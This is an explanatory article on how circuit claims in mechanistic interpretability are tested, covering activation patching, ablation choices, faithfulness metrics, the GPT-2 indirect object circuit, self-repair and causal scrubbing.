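# How circuit claims in mechanistic interpretability are tested, and how different methods can share an error

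## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A network learns its rules during training, rather than being given them by a programmer, and they are spread over millions or billions of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering these rules to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

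A typical result is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that the researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Inspection alone can't confirm this claim, because even a small language model has too many parts interacting in too many ways. Researchers therefore test it with interventions, in which they alter something inside the running network and measure how the output changes. The meaning of that measurement depends a good deal on how they alter the network.

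### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next.

Inside, each position in the text has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for position $i$ at layer $l$ as

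$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention layer and $f$ the output of the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms each position on its own). An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and the heads carry information from one position to another. Researchers call the running vector $h$ the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, as Elhage and colleagues point out: at any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its own result. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits.

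The stream is a sum, so the input to a head in layer 9 contains the output of every component in layers 1 to 8 as a separate term. We can therefore draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLP layers and the final logits, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. Intervening on a node changes that component's output for all later readers, while intervening on an edge changes it for only one.

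A circuit is then a subgraph, and the researcher chooses how finely to divide the model into nodes. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so there are 144 heads to examine in a coarse analysis. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a finer division and treats each head at each token position as a separate node.

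### Mattering, sufficing and computing

A circuit claim can mean any of three things. The weakest is that the components matter, so disturbing them changes the behaviour. A stronger claim is that they suffice, so the behaviour survives when everything else is disturbed. The most ambitious is that they carry out a particular algorithm, with specific intermediate results in specific places. Researchers and their readers often switch between these claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

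A component can matter to a task without being nearly sufficient for it. If a head supplies the information that the text is in English, disturbing it will hurt almost any task. Components that are sufficient for a task can also appear not to matter in the simple test. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, either can perform the task, so removing only one changes nothing.

The gap between sufficing and computing is harder to see. A researcher could identify exactly the right components and still be wrong about the rule they compute. In the task called indirect object identification, a competent model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds all the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Another possible rule is to output the name that is not the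 subject of the last clause. Both rules give the same answer on every sentence of this pattern, but they can differ on other sentences. If Mary is also named a second time before John hands over the drink, the first rule has no name left to output, while the second still gives "Mary".

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between locating a behaviour in a model and understanding how the model implements it, and recommends different methods for each.

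### One patching experiment

The standard tool for locating a behaviour is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation (its output on a given input) with its value on another input. The two inputs are a clean prompt, which is the sentence above, and a corrupted prompt, which differs only by a change that alters the right answer. Here the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer is "John".

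The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. The correct answer is always the one that is correct for the clean prompt, so here the score is always Mary's logit minus John's. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Run | Input | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
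| Clean | "… John gave a drink to" | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Corrupted | "… Mary gave a drink to" | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Patched | Clean prompt, with one head's output from the corrupted run | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The researcher first runs the clean prompt and records the logit difference, then runs the corrupted prompt and saves the activations. In the patched run, the researcher uses the clean prompt again but replaces the output of the head under study with its saved output from the corrupted run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual. The logit difference drops from 4 to 2, a quarter of the distance between the clean and corrupted runs. The researcher repeats this for every head and averages over many sentences, which gives a map of where the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

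The patch can also go from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the version in the table noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose component C needs the correct outputs of both A and B to produce its own. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of A or B, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one leaves it intact, so noising misses both.

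"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide that adapts these techniques for non-experts, calls an activation causally sufficient in a given context if patching it in shifts the output towards the other prompt's answer. But a late component's clean activation already contains the results of everything upstream of it. Patching in the whole residual stream just before the logits restores the answer perfectly, but doesn't show where the model computed it. Heimersheim and Nanda say that a successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit. Testing whether a whole circuit is sufficient requires disturbing everything outside it.

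One reason to use the logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary" is that it cancels out the effect of any component that raises both names equally, for example by signalling that some name comes next. It also roughly follows the additive structure of the residual stream, while probability does not. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other logits. But the logit difference can make a damaging patch look like a partial recovery. Suppose a patch into the corrupted run disrupts the computation and leaves both names' logits at 8 (an invented figure). The logit difference rises from −4 to 0, so half the behaviour appears to have been restored, even though the logit for "Mary" has fallen. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual answers as well.

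Patching also cannot detect components that respond only to what the two prompts have in common. Both sentences above repeat a name, so a component that registers only that some name is repeated can have the same output on each, and patching it will then have no effect. To find it, the researcher needs another corrupted prompt, such as one with three different names.

To test a proposed algorithm, a researcher uses the same operation but predicts the result in advance. In an interchange intervention, the researcher swaps an internal value between two inputs and checks that the output responds as the algorithm requires. Suppose the model answers "Mary" to a prompt that names Mary and John and then repeats John, and the hypothesis is that a certain head's output represents "the second name is the repeated one". The researcher replaces that output with the head's output on "When Alice and Bob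 went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The second name is repeated there too, so the answer should stay "Mary". If the head's output instead represents "Bob is the repeated name", the swap should disrupt the answer, because ruling out Bob doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. An ordinary patching map wouldn't distinguish these two hypotheses, because it measures only how much each component matters.

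### What an ablation removes

Ablation removes a component's information by overwriting its activation, and how much goes depends on the replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's entire output with zeros, including any constant part that later components rely on as a baseline. Zero has no special status inside a network, so the ablation may produce a state that never arose in training. Rai and colleagues warn that performance may then drop because the state is unfamiliar, not because the component's contribution is missing.

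Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. Wang and colleagues average over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, so the replacement keeps the grammar but loses the identity of the names and the fact that one repeats. Averaging over the two-name sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, because one does in all of them. The average can also be a value the component never produces. For example, if a component's values lie on a circle, their mean falls inside the circle rather than on it.

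Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with its value on a single other input, which Mueller and colleagues describe as mean ablation with a sample of one. Noising with a corrupted prompt is one example. The replacement is a value the network does produce. It keeps what the two inputs share and removes what differs, but it also adds information from the other input. In the patched run above, the head's output carries the wrong repeated name rather than no information about which name repeats.

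So the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the two-name sentence as an example. Under zero ablation, a circuit must include whatever determines that a name comes next. Under mean ablation, the average activations already carry that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

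### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers can run a circuit more or less by itself by ablating the rest of the model. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $C(x)$ the logits on prompt $x$ after this ablation. Wang and colleagues define three criteria using $F(C)$, the average logit difference of $C(x)$ over the task's prompts.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The quantity

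$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

should be small. Researchers often report the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$ as a percentage instead. If the full model averages 4 and the circuit 3.4 (invented), the circuit recovers 85%. The percentage can exceed 100 or fall below zero, and 120% is no better than 80% if the aim is to match the model. Usage varies here: Mueller and colleagues note that some authors count a circuit as faithful when it captures everything the model does, counterproductive components included, and others when it captures only the parts that help.

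Completeness is whether the circuit contains every component the model uses for the behaviour. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ ablated as well". In other words, the circuit and the model should go on matching as the researcher damages both in the same way. Return to the network with two copies of the same machinery, $C_1$ and $C_2$, where either will do. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. Ablate all of $C_1$, however, and the supposed circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with $C_2$. The mismatch exposes the missing half.

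Minimality is whether the circuit needs every component in it. The whole network is trivially faithful and complete, so something has to penalise padding. For each component $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there to deal with redundancy. In the circuit made of both copies, removing one component of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ is running. Ablate $C_2$ first, and the same removal destroys the behaviour.

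Completeness is hard to check fully because a circuit of 20 components has over a million subsets. In practice, researchers test a sample and hope it includes the subsets that would reveal a failure. The three formulas also don't test which algorithm the circuit implements, so a circuit can score well on all of them even if the explanation of what its parts compute is wrong.

### Artefacts, and why agreement can mislead

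A measurement artefact is a result caused by the measurement method rather than by the thing being measured. For example, a working thermometer hung in direct sunlight may read 31 degrees when the air is at 24, because the sun heats its casing.

Suppose a second thermometer, of a different make and working on a different principle, hangs beside the first and also reads about 31. The two agree because the same sun is heating both, so their agreement shouldn't reassure someone who wants to know the air temperature. This is a shared artefact, meaning a measurement artefact that affects several methods at once, so that they agree for a reason other than the one under study. Adding more thermometers to the same wall or averaging their readings won't help, but putting one in the shade would.

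Circuit methods have many steps in common, so they can share errors. If zero ablation pushes a network into an unfamiliar state, two methods that both rely on it may flag the same component for that reason alone. Two methods that use the same corrupted prompts will miss the same things. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for each patching experiment and treat agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one alone. This helps guard against a quirk in one metric, but every metric is computed from the same patched run, so whatever the patch did to the network can affect them all. Miller and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' choices of method as well as the circuit.

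A circuit needs stronger support when it is offered as evidence about safety than when it is only of scientific interest. Elhage and colleagues hoped from the start that reverse-engineering would help explain safety problems in language models and perhaps anticipate new ones. Mueller and colleagues describe a model that refuses a user's request. It may refuse because of an internal representation of toxicity, or because the request mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. The two mechanisms could produce identical refusals on a given set of test prompts, but only the first is likely to keep working when the wording changes. A reviewer who has seen a circuit labelled "toxicity", with a high faithfulness score and two methods in agreement, may stop trying new prompts, while a reviewer who knew nothing about the mechanism would have every reason to continue.

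## The indirect object identification circuit and its faithfulness score

Before 2022, researchers usually supported a claim about a mechanism with several kinds of evidence that agreed. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They claimed that these neurons respond to curved edges, each most strongly to a different orientation. They generated the images that excite each neuron most, examined the photographs that excited it, and rotated artificial curves to check that one neuron's response rose as its neighbour's fell. They also read the network's weights to see how earlier line detectors feed into the curve detectors. These procedures differ, so a flaw in the generated images, for instance, wouldn't affect the reading of the weights.

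*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) made a similar argument about a type of attention head in language models. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that it will come next, so after "A B … A" it raises the logit of "B". The paper counted a head as an induction head if it showed both this attention pattern and this effect on the logit in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Its larger claim was that such heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its context. There was causal evidence for this in small models, where ablating the heads damaged the ability. The evidence in large models was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same stage of training, which is a correlation.

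Unlike the two studies above, Wang and colleagues summarised their evidence in a score for how much of a behaviour the named components reproduce on their own. The task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averages 3.56.

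To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the logits with a technique called path patching. Ordinary patching can't show whether a head acts on the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates one route:

1. The researcher records the model's activations on the original sentence and on the same template filled with three unrelated names.
2. The model processes the original sentence again, with the chosen head's output taken from the three-name run and every other head held at its original output. The MLP layers recompute, but no later head can react.
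3. Any change in the logits must then have come from the chosen head without passing through another head. If the target is another head's input instead, the researcher saves what that input would have been and runs the model once more with only that input replaced.

In the first round, Wang and colleagues found three heads near the end of the model that raise the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's, and two that lower it. In later rounds, they looked for the heads that influence those three, then for the heads that influence those in turn. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, though their conference abstract gives 28. It covers 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

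| Class | Heads | Role claimed for them |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that record to produce the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pass the signal on and steer the name movers away from "John" |
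| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the right name's logit when the name movers are missing |

Path patching locates the heads but doesn't show what they compute, so Wang and colleagues tested the heads' roles separately. For the name movers, they simulated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

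The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name itself or the position where it first occurs. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues built sentences that preserve one and reverse or scramble the other, then patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. Reversing only the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. Scrambling only the name left it at 2.45. These heads therefore work mostly by blocking a position, although the algorithm is usually summarized as discarding a repeated name.

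The evidence for the induction heads is weaker. Two of the four pass Olsson's tests on repeated random tokens, while Wang and colleagues call the other two "fuzzy". In this circuit, even the two that pass supply a pointer to the first "John" rather than predict the next token, and the researchers didn't work out how. Wang and colleagues also list several checks on the induction and duplicate token heads that they had no time to run.

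### What the 87% measures

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, using mean activations from the three-name sentences. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 0.87$$

This is the 87% that later papers cite. The MLP layers kept running throughout, because the study covers only attention heads. Ablating every MLP layer after the first takes the logit difference to −1.1, so the model can't do the task without them. The 26 heads therefore rely on a large part of the network that the circuit doesn't explain to reproduce 87% of the behaviour.

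A comparison in the same study shows that a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and fewer induction and duplicate token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. Its weakness appeared only in the completeness test. When they ablated the same heads in the naive circuit and in the model, the model often performed much better because it had spare heads that the naive circuit lacked.

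A full completeness test of the 26-head circuit would require ablating about 67 million sets of heads. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets and then each whole class of heads, and the circuit stayed close to the model every time. They then searched for mismatches by building sets one head at a time. Some of these sets produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, and they acknowledge that the circuit fails the most challenging tests. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the classes were mixed like this, the researchers couldn't tell what the circuit was missing. The smaller naive circuit did about as badly under this search, so the strictest test didn't show that the larger circuit was more complete.

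In the minimality test, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of other ablated heads. This is a low bar, and because the test uses the absolute value of the change, it can count a harmful component as a needed one. For example, after the other two name movers were removed, removing the name mover 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

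In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show the same weakness with a toy network. One component does the whole task, and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing either constant alone ruins the answer, so the three components together count as minimal even though the first would be enough. The completeness formula also includes the case where nothing extra is ablated, which is the faithfulness test. A circuit can therefore fail "completeness" because it contains a harmful extra component, and pass once that component is removed. These examples show that the formulas could miss either fault, not that the 26-head circuit has one.

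Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting which name repeats, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence such as "Mary was tired" before the clause in which John hands over the drink. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%, and the logit difference dropped to 1.23. Inserting the same kind of sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. This is good evidence that duplication matters. However, 23% is too high for a model that only avoids the subject of the last clause, and too low for one that discards every repeated name and then chooses at random. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

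### Why removing an important head may change little

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching after the ablation, other heads had begun to raise the right name's logit, and one of the two negative heads had switched from lowering it to raising it. They classed as backups the eight strongest of the new heads that didn't already belong to another class. In the intact model, four of these resemble weak name movers, while the rest copy both names equally or favour the wrong one.

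The surprise arises because a component's direct and total effects can differ. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect, which ablation measures, also includes how later components respond. If later heads compensate for most of the loss when a head is ablated, that head can have a large direct effect but a small total effect. The head matters in the intact model because it contributes directly to the answer, but ablation measures how well the model performs without it.

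Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport the baseball player Honus Wagner plays. They ablated one layer at a time and compared the direct effects of all the later layers before and after. When they ablated middle layers, changes in the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

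Some of this was real substitution, in which a later attention layer increased its contribution. But some of it came from late MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer. When the ablation weakened that answer, these layers suppressed it less, but no component took over the ablated component's work.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect also holds for single heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as a head's direct effect on the right token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later changes in the model must have supplied the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models show self-repair on average, but the amount varies greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right token's logit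 even rises after the ablation.

Part of this self-repair is a measurement artefact. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a useful head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number. This enlarges every remaining contribution, including those that favour the right answer, without any later component responding to the removal. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, contributes most. Zero ablation shrank the stream on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. Across many layers, the rescaling offset 30% of a head's direct effect, which they offer only as a rough indication. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed during the test.

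Rushing and Nanda also question the label "backup". On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. The heads also began moving names on the original task when Rushing and Nanda fed them the residual stream that the name movers read. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal, which the name movers normally cancel after acting on it. Rushing and Nanda present this as speculation and note evidence against it as a general account of how models work. Even so, the results on general text show that a head's apparent role can depend on the sentences in the test set.

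Self-repair makes circuits somewhat harder to find. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even when later layers hide part of their effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. Self-repair also complicates the choice of what a circuit should include. Niels and Iván point out that a circuit can only score well on completeness if it contains every backup head, and one could argue for or against that requirement. The backup heads matter less to someone who wants to know how the intact model answers than to someone who plans to disable the name movers and needs to know whether the behaviour will stop.

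### Six choices behind one score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined how the details of patching affect its results in order to recommend good practice. They compared patching one layer with patching several, using activations from another prompt with using random noise, and scoring by logit difference with scoring by probability. They warned that noise, like zero ablation, can push a model far from its usual states. Miller and colleagues looked at a wider range of choices and concluded that some of them have no single correct option.

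They describe six choices in designing an ablation test. The researcher decides how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons, and whether to replace the output of a node, a single edge, or a whole path from input to output. The replacement value may be zero, a mean, noise or an activation from another input. It may apply at every token position or only at the positions that the circuit specifies. The researcher can destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and can make the change inside the circuit or everywhere else.

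The last two choices affect how strict the test is. If the model runs on the clean prompt and the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, information about the answer can reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run is a looser test, because the clean signal can then spread from the circuit through connections that the circuit leaves out. Researchers have used both tests to measure faithfulness.

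Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that no two had made the same six choices.

| Subject of the study | Division of the model | Part replaced | Replacement value | Token positions | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean activations | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Clean activations | Specific | Restore the circuit |
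| Indirect object identification | Heads | Nodes to evaluate, paths to discover | Mean | Specific | Ablate the rest |
| Automated discovery (ACDC) | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted activations | All | Ablate the rest |
| Python docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Clean activations | All to evaluate, specific to discover | Restore the circuit |
| Comparing numbers | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted activations | All | Ablate the rest |
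| Athletes and their sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted activations | Specific | Ablate the rest |

A faithfulness score of 80% in one row and 90% in another would therefore not show that the second circuit is better.

### The same circuit under different tests

Miller and colleagues re-scored the 26-head circuit to find out how much these choices matter. It was already the most studied circuit in any language model. Researchers have since tested it with formal hypothesis tests and, in 2026, repeated circuit discovery on the same task.

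Miller and colleagues first changed the test to ablate individual connections between heads (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes). Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of specific connections, but in the test that gave 87% they ablated whole heads. This left in place any connection between two heads in the circuit, including ones absent from their diagram, such as those running directly from the previous token heads to the name movers. The 87% is therefore the score of a circuit with more connections than the published one. When Miller and colleagues ablated the extra connections too, the median score was well over 100%, and they put the average close to 150% in a post about the paper. The isolated circuit now favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model does. They find this worrying because the edge-level test best matches the original claim.

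Other changes lowered the score. Resampling from single three-name sentences gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes. Ablating at every token position, rather than only outside the positions given in the circuit, also lowered the score. Some scores fell below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Miller and colleagues suggest that such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

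The score even depends on the number of sentences used to compute the mean. It rises steadily as the sample grows, and a mean over about four sentences reproduces the reported 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an oversight in the code divided the intended sample among all the templates. They attribute the trend to traces of particular names, which remain in an average over very few sentences and push the model towards particular wrong answers. A similar effect might also explain a discrepancy that the original paper doesn't discuss. An appendix table on minimality lists the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62, not 3.10, which would make the score 74%.

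The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score. As an invented example, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the first method gives 100%, because the circuit's shortfall of 1 on the first prompt cancels its excess of 1 on the second. The second method gives 187.5%, the average of 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second.

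The real data have the same problem on a larger scale. Miller and colleagues recorded scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some prompts, and even the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Scores are consistently higher for sentences that begin with the repeated name ("When John and Mary … John gave") than for those that begin with the other name. The extreme percentages partly result from dividing by a small number, so they may exaggerate the disagreement. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) avoided this problem by measuring the divergence between the full output distributions of the circuit and the model. They searched for the inputs on which the two differ most, and found that the circuit fails to behave like the model even on some ordinary sentences from the task.

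Not all of this variation counts against the circuit, because some of the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues saw this in a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they instead resampled its activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those activations pointed to the other sport.

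For other differences between methods, the claim being tested determines the right choice. If the claim is about edges, the researcher should ablate edges, and if it names token positions, the test should be specific to those positions. A reader of Miller and colleagues' post argued that a clear enough question always determines the right ablation, and Miller and colleagues agreed that this was their point. They also accepted a correction that "mean ablation" is incomplete until the researcher says what data the mean is taken over. An average over general web text would remove the information that a name comes next, while an average over three-name sentences would keep it.

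Miller and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny transformer whose mechanism was known because it had been compiled from a program rather than trained. The model calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of the same length. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy.

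Conmy and colleagues (2023) had used this network to evaluate three automatic discovery methods, including their own, ACDC, which ablates edges one at a time. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but the methods used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead scored the methods against the edges needed under resampling, and adapted the two node-based methods to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. The original comparison had penalised them for leaving out an edge that their own ablation could not detect.

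## Causal scrubbing and hypothesis tests: tests a circuit can fail

The 87% score for the indirect object circuit had no pass mark, so readers had to decide whether it was high enough. Other researchers have designed tests that require stating the claim precisely enough to predict that some interventions will leave the output unchanged, or will change it to a particular answer. The researcher then runs those interventions. If the output differs from the prediction, at least part of the claim is wrong.

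### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) derives such a test mechanically from the hypothesis. The researcher draws the model as one graph and the proposed explanation as a smaller one, then pairs each node of the explanation with a node of the model. The researcher is claiming that any unpaired model node is irrelevant.

Their example is a model that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, D answers "yes" if either check succeeds, and C does nothing useful. The test then runs as follows:

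1. The researcher draws a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which D should answer "yes".
2. If the hypothesis is right, any other input with the answer "yes" should serve D equally well. The researcher draws one at random, say (2, 9, 1).
3. On that input, A's check fails and B's succeeds. The researcher now draws a separate input for each of them, one on which A's check also fails and one on which B's also succeeds.
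4. Everything else should be irrelevant, including the second and third numbers that A receives, the first and third that B receives, and the whole output of C. The researcher takes all of these from random inputs.
5. The model computes its answer from this mixture, and the researcher compares it with the correct answer for the reference input. After many repetitions, the average shows how well the "scrubbed" model performs.

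Causal scrubbing is stricter than the ablation tests described so far. In those tests, the components inside the circuit still receive the clean prompt and can use anything in it. Causal scrubbing also removes information inside the circuit, leaving each component only the feature it supposedly uses. If A depends on the third number, contrary to the hypothesis, the scrubbed model will probably make mistakes.

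The result is a share of performance recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The baseline is the loss when the hypothesis explains nothing, and the researcher has to choose how to measure it.

### Brackets and induction heads

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesised that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equally many opening and closing brackets, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. They then added claims about how the heads obtain this information. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance with only the added claims about the first two heads, 84% with only those about the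 third, and 72% with both sets. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis was reasonable but wrong in some details.

The 72% sounds better than it is because it is measured against a very high baseline loss of 4.30. The researchers got this baseline by shuffling the correct labels, which makes the model often confidently wrong. The scrubbed model that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored the brackets and always gave the overall proportion of balanced strings as its probability would have a loss of about 0.57, and the researchers later acknowledged that their scrubbed model does worse than this.

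A lower score also doesn't make the detailed hypothesis worse than the vague one, because more detailed claims permit more replacements. The most detailed version here combined up to 51 different inputs in one run. A hypothesis that every part of the model matters in every respect permits no replacements, so it scores 100%.

The second application was to induction heads in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and uses the resulting attention weights to determine which values to copy. In the standard account of induction, the query and the value come directly from the token embeddings, while the key comes from a first-layer head that records which token came before.

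The companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, gives the share of the loss recovered for this account and four revisions of it. Here 0% is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text, so the percentages aren't comparable with those for the bracket model.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
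| Also allow the average attention of all first-layer heads to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replace that last step with a specific claim about three of the heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Each part of the standard account looks tolerable when tested separately, but together they recover only 35%. The researchers preferred the final version, which scored 86%, to one that scored 91%, because it says more about what the first-layer heads do. However, they used the scores to guide their revisions, and developed all of them on the same kind of text with the same replacement sequences. The 86% is therefore partly a result of fitting the hypothesis to the data, unlike the 35%, which came from testing an existing account. Fresh text would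 be a fairer test of the final version.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing because its errors cancel. Suppose it leaves out one component that raises the model's score by 0.5 and another that lowers it by 0.5 (invented figures). Scrubbing removes both effects, so the score stays the same and the hypothesis looks complete. Redwood Research cites the negative name mover heads in the indirect object circuit as real examples of components that hurt performance and could hide an omission in this way.

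Errors can also cancel across inputs in causal scrubbing, as they can in an averaged faithfulness score. Erik, who compared the method with related ones, notes that it checks the average loss before and after scrubbing rather than the outputs on each input.

The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. An early version of the bracket hypothesis omitted the check that the string starts with an opening bracket, and it still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but a researcher couldn't have told from the 88% what was missing.

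Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would make a pass more convincing, though the method depends on the adversary finding the right addition.

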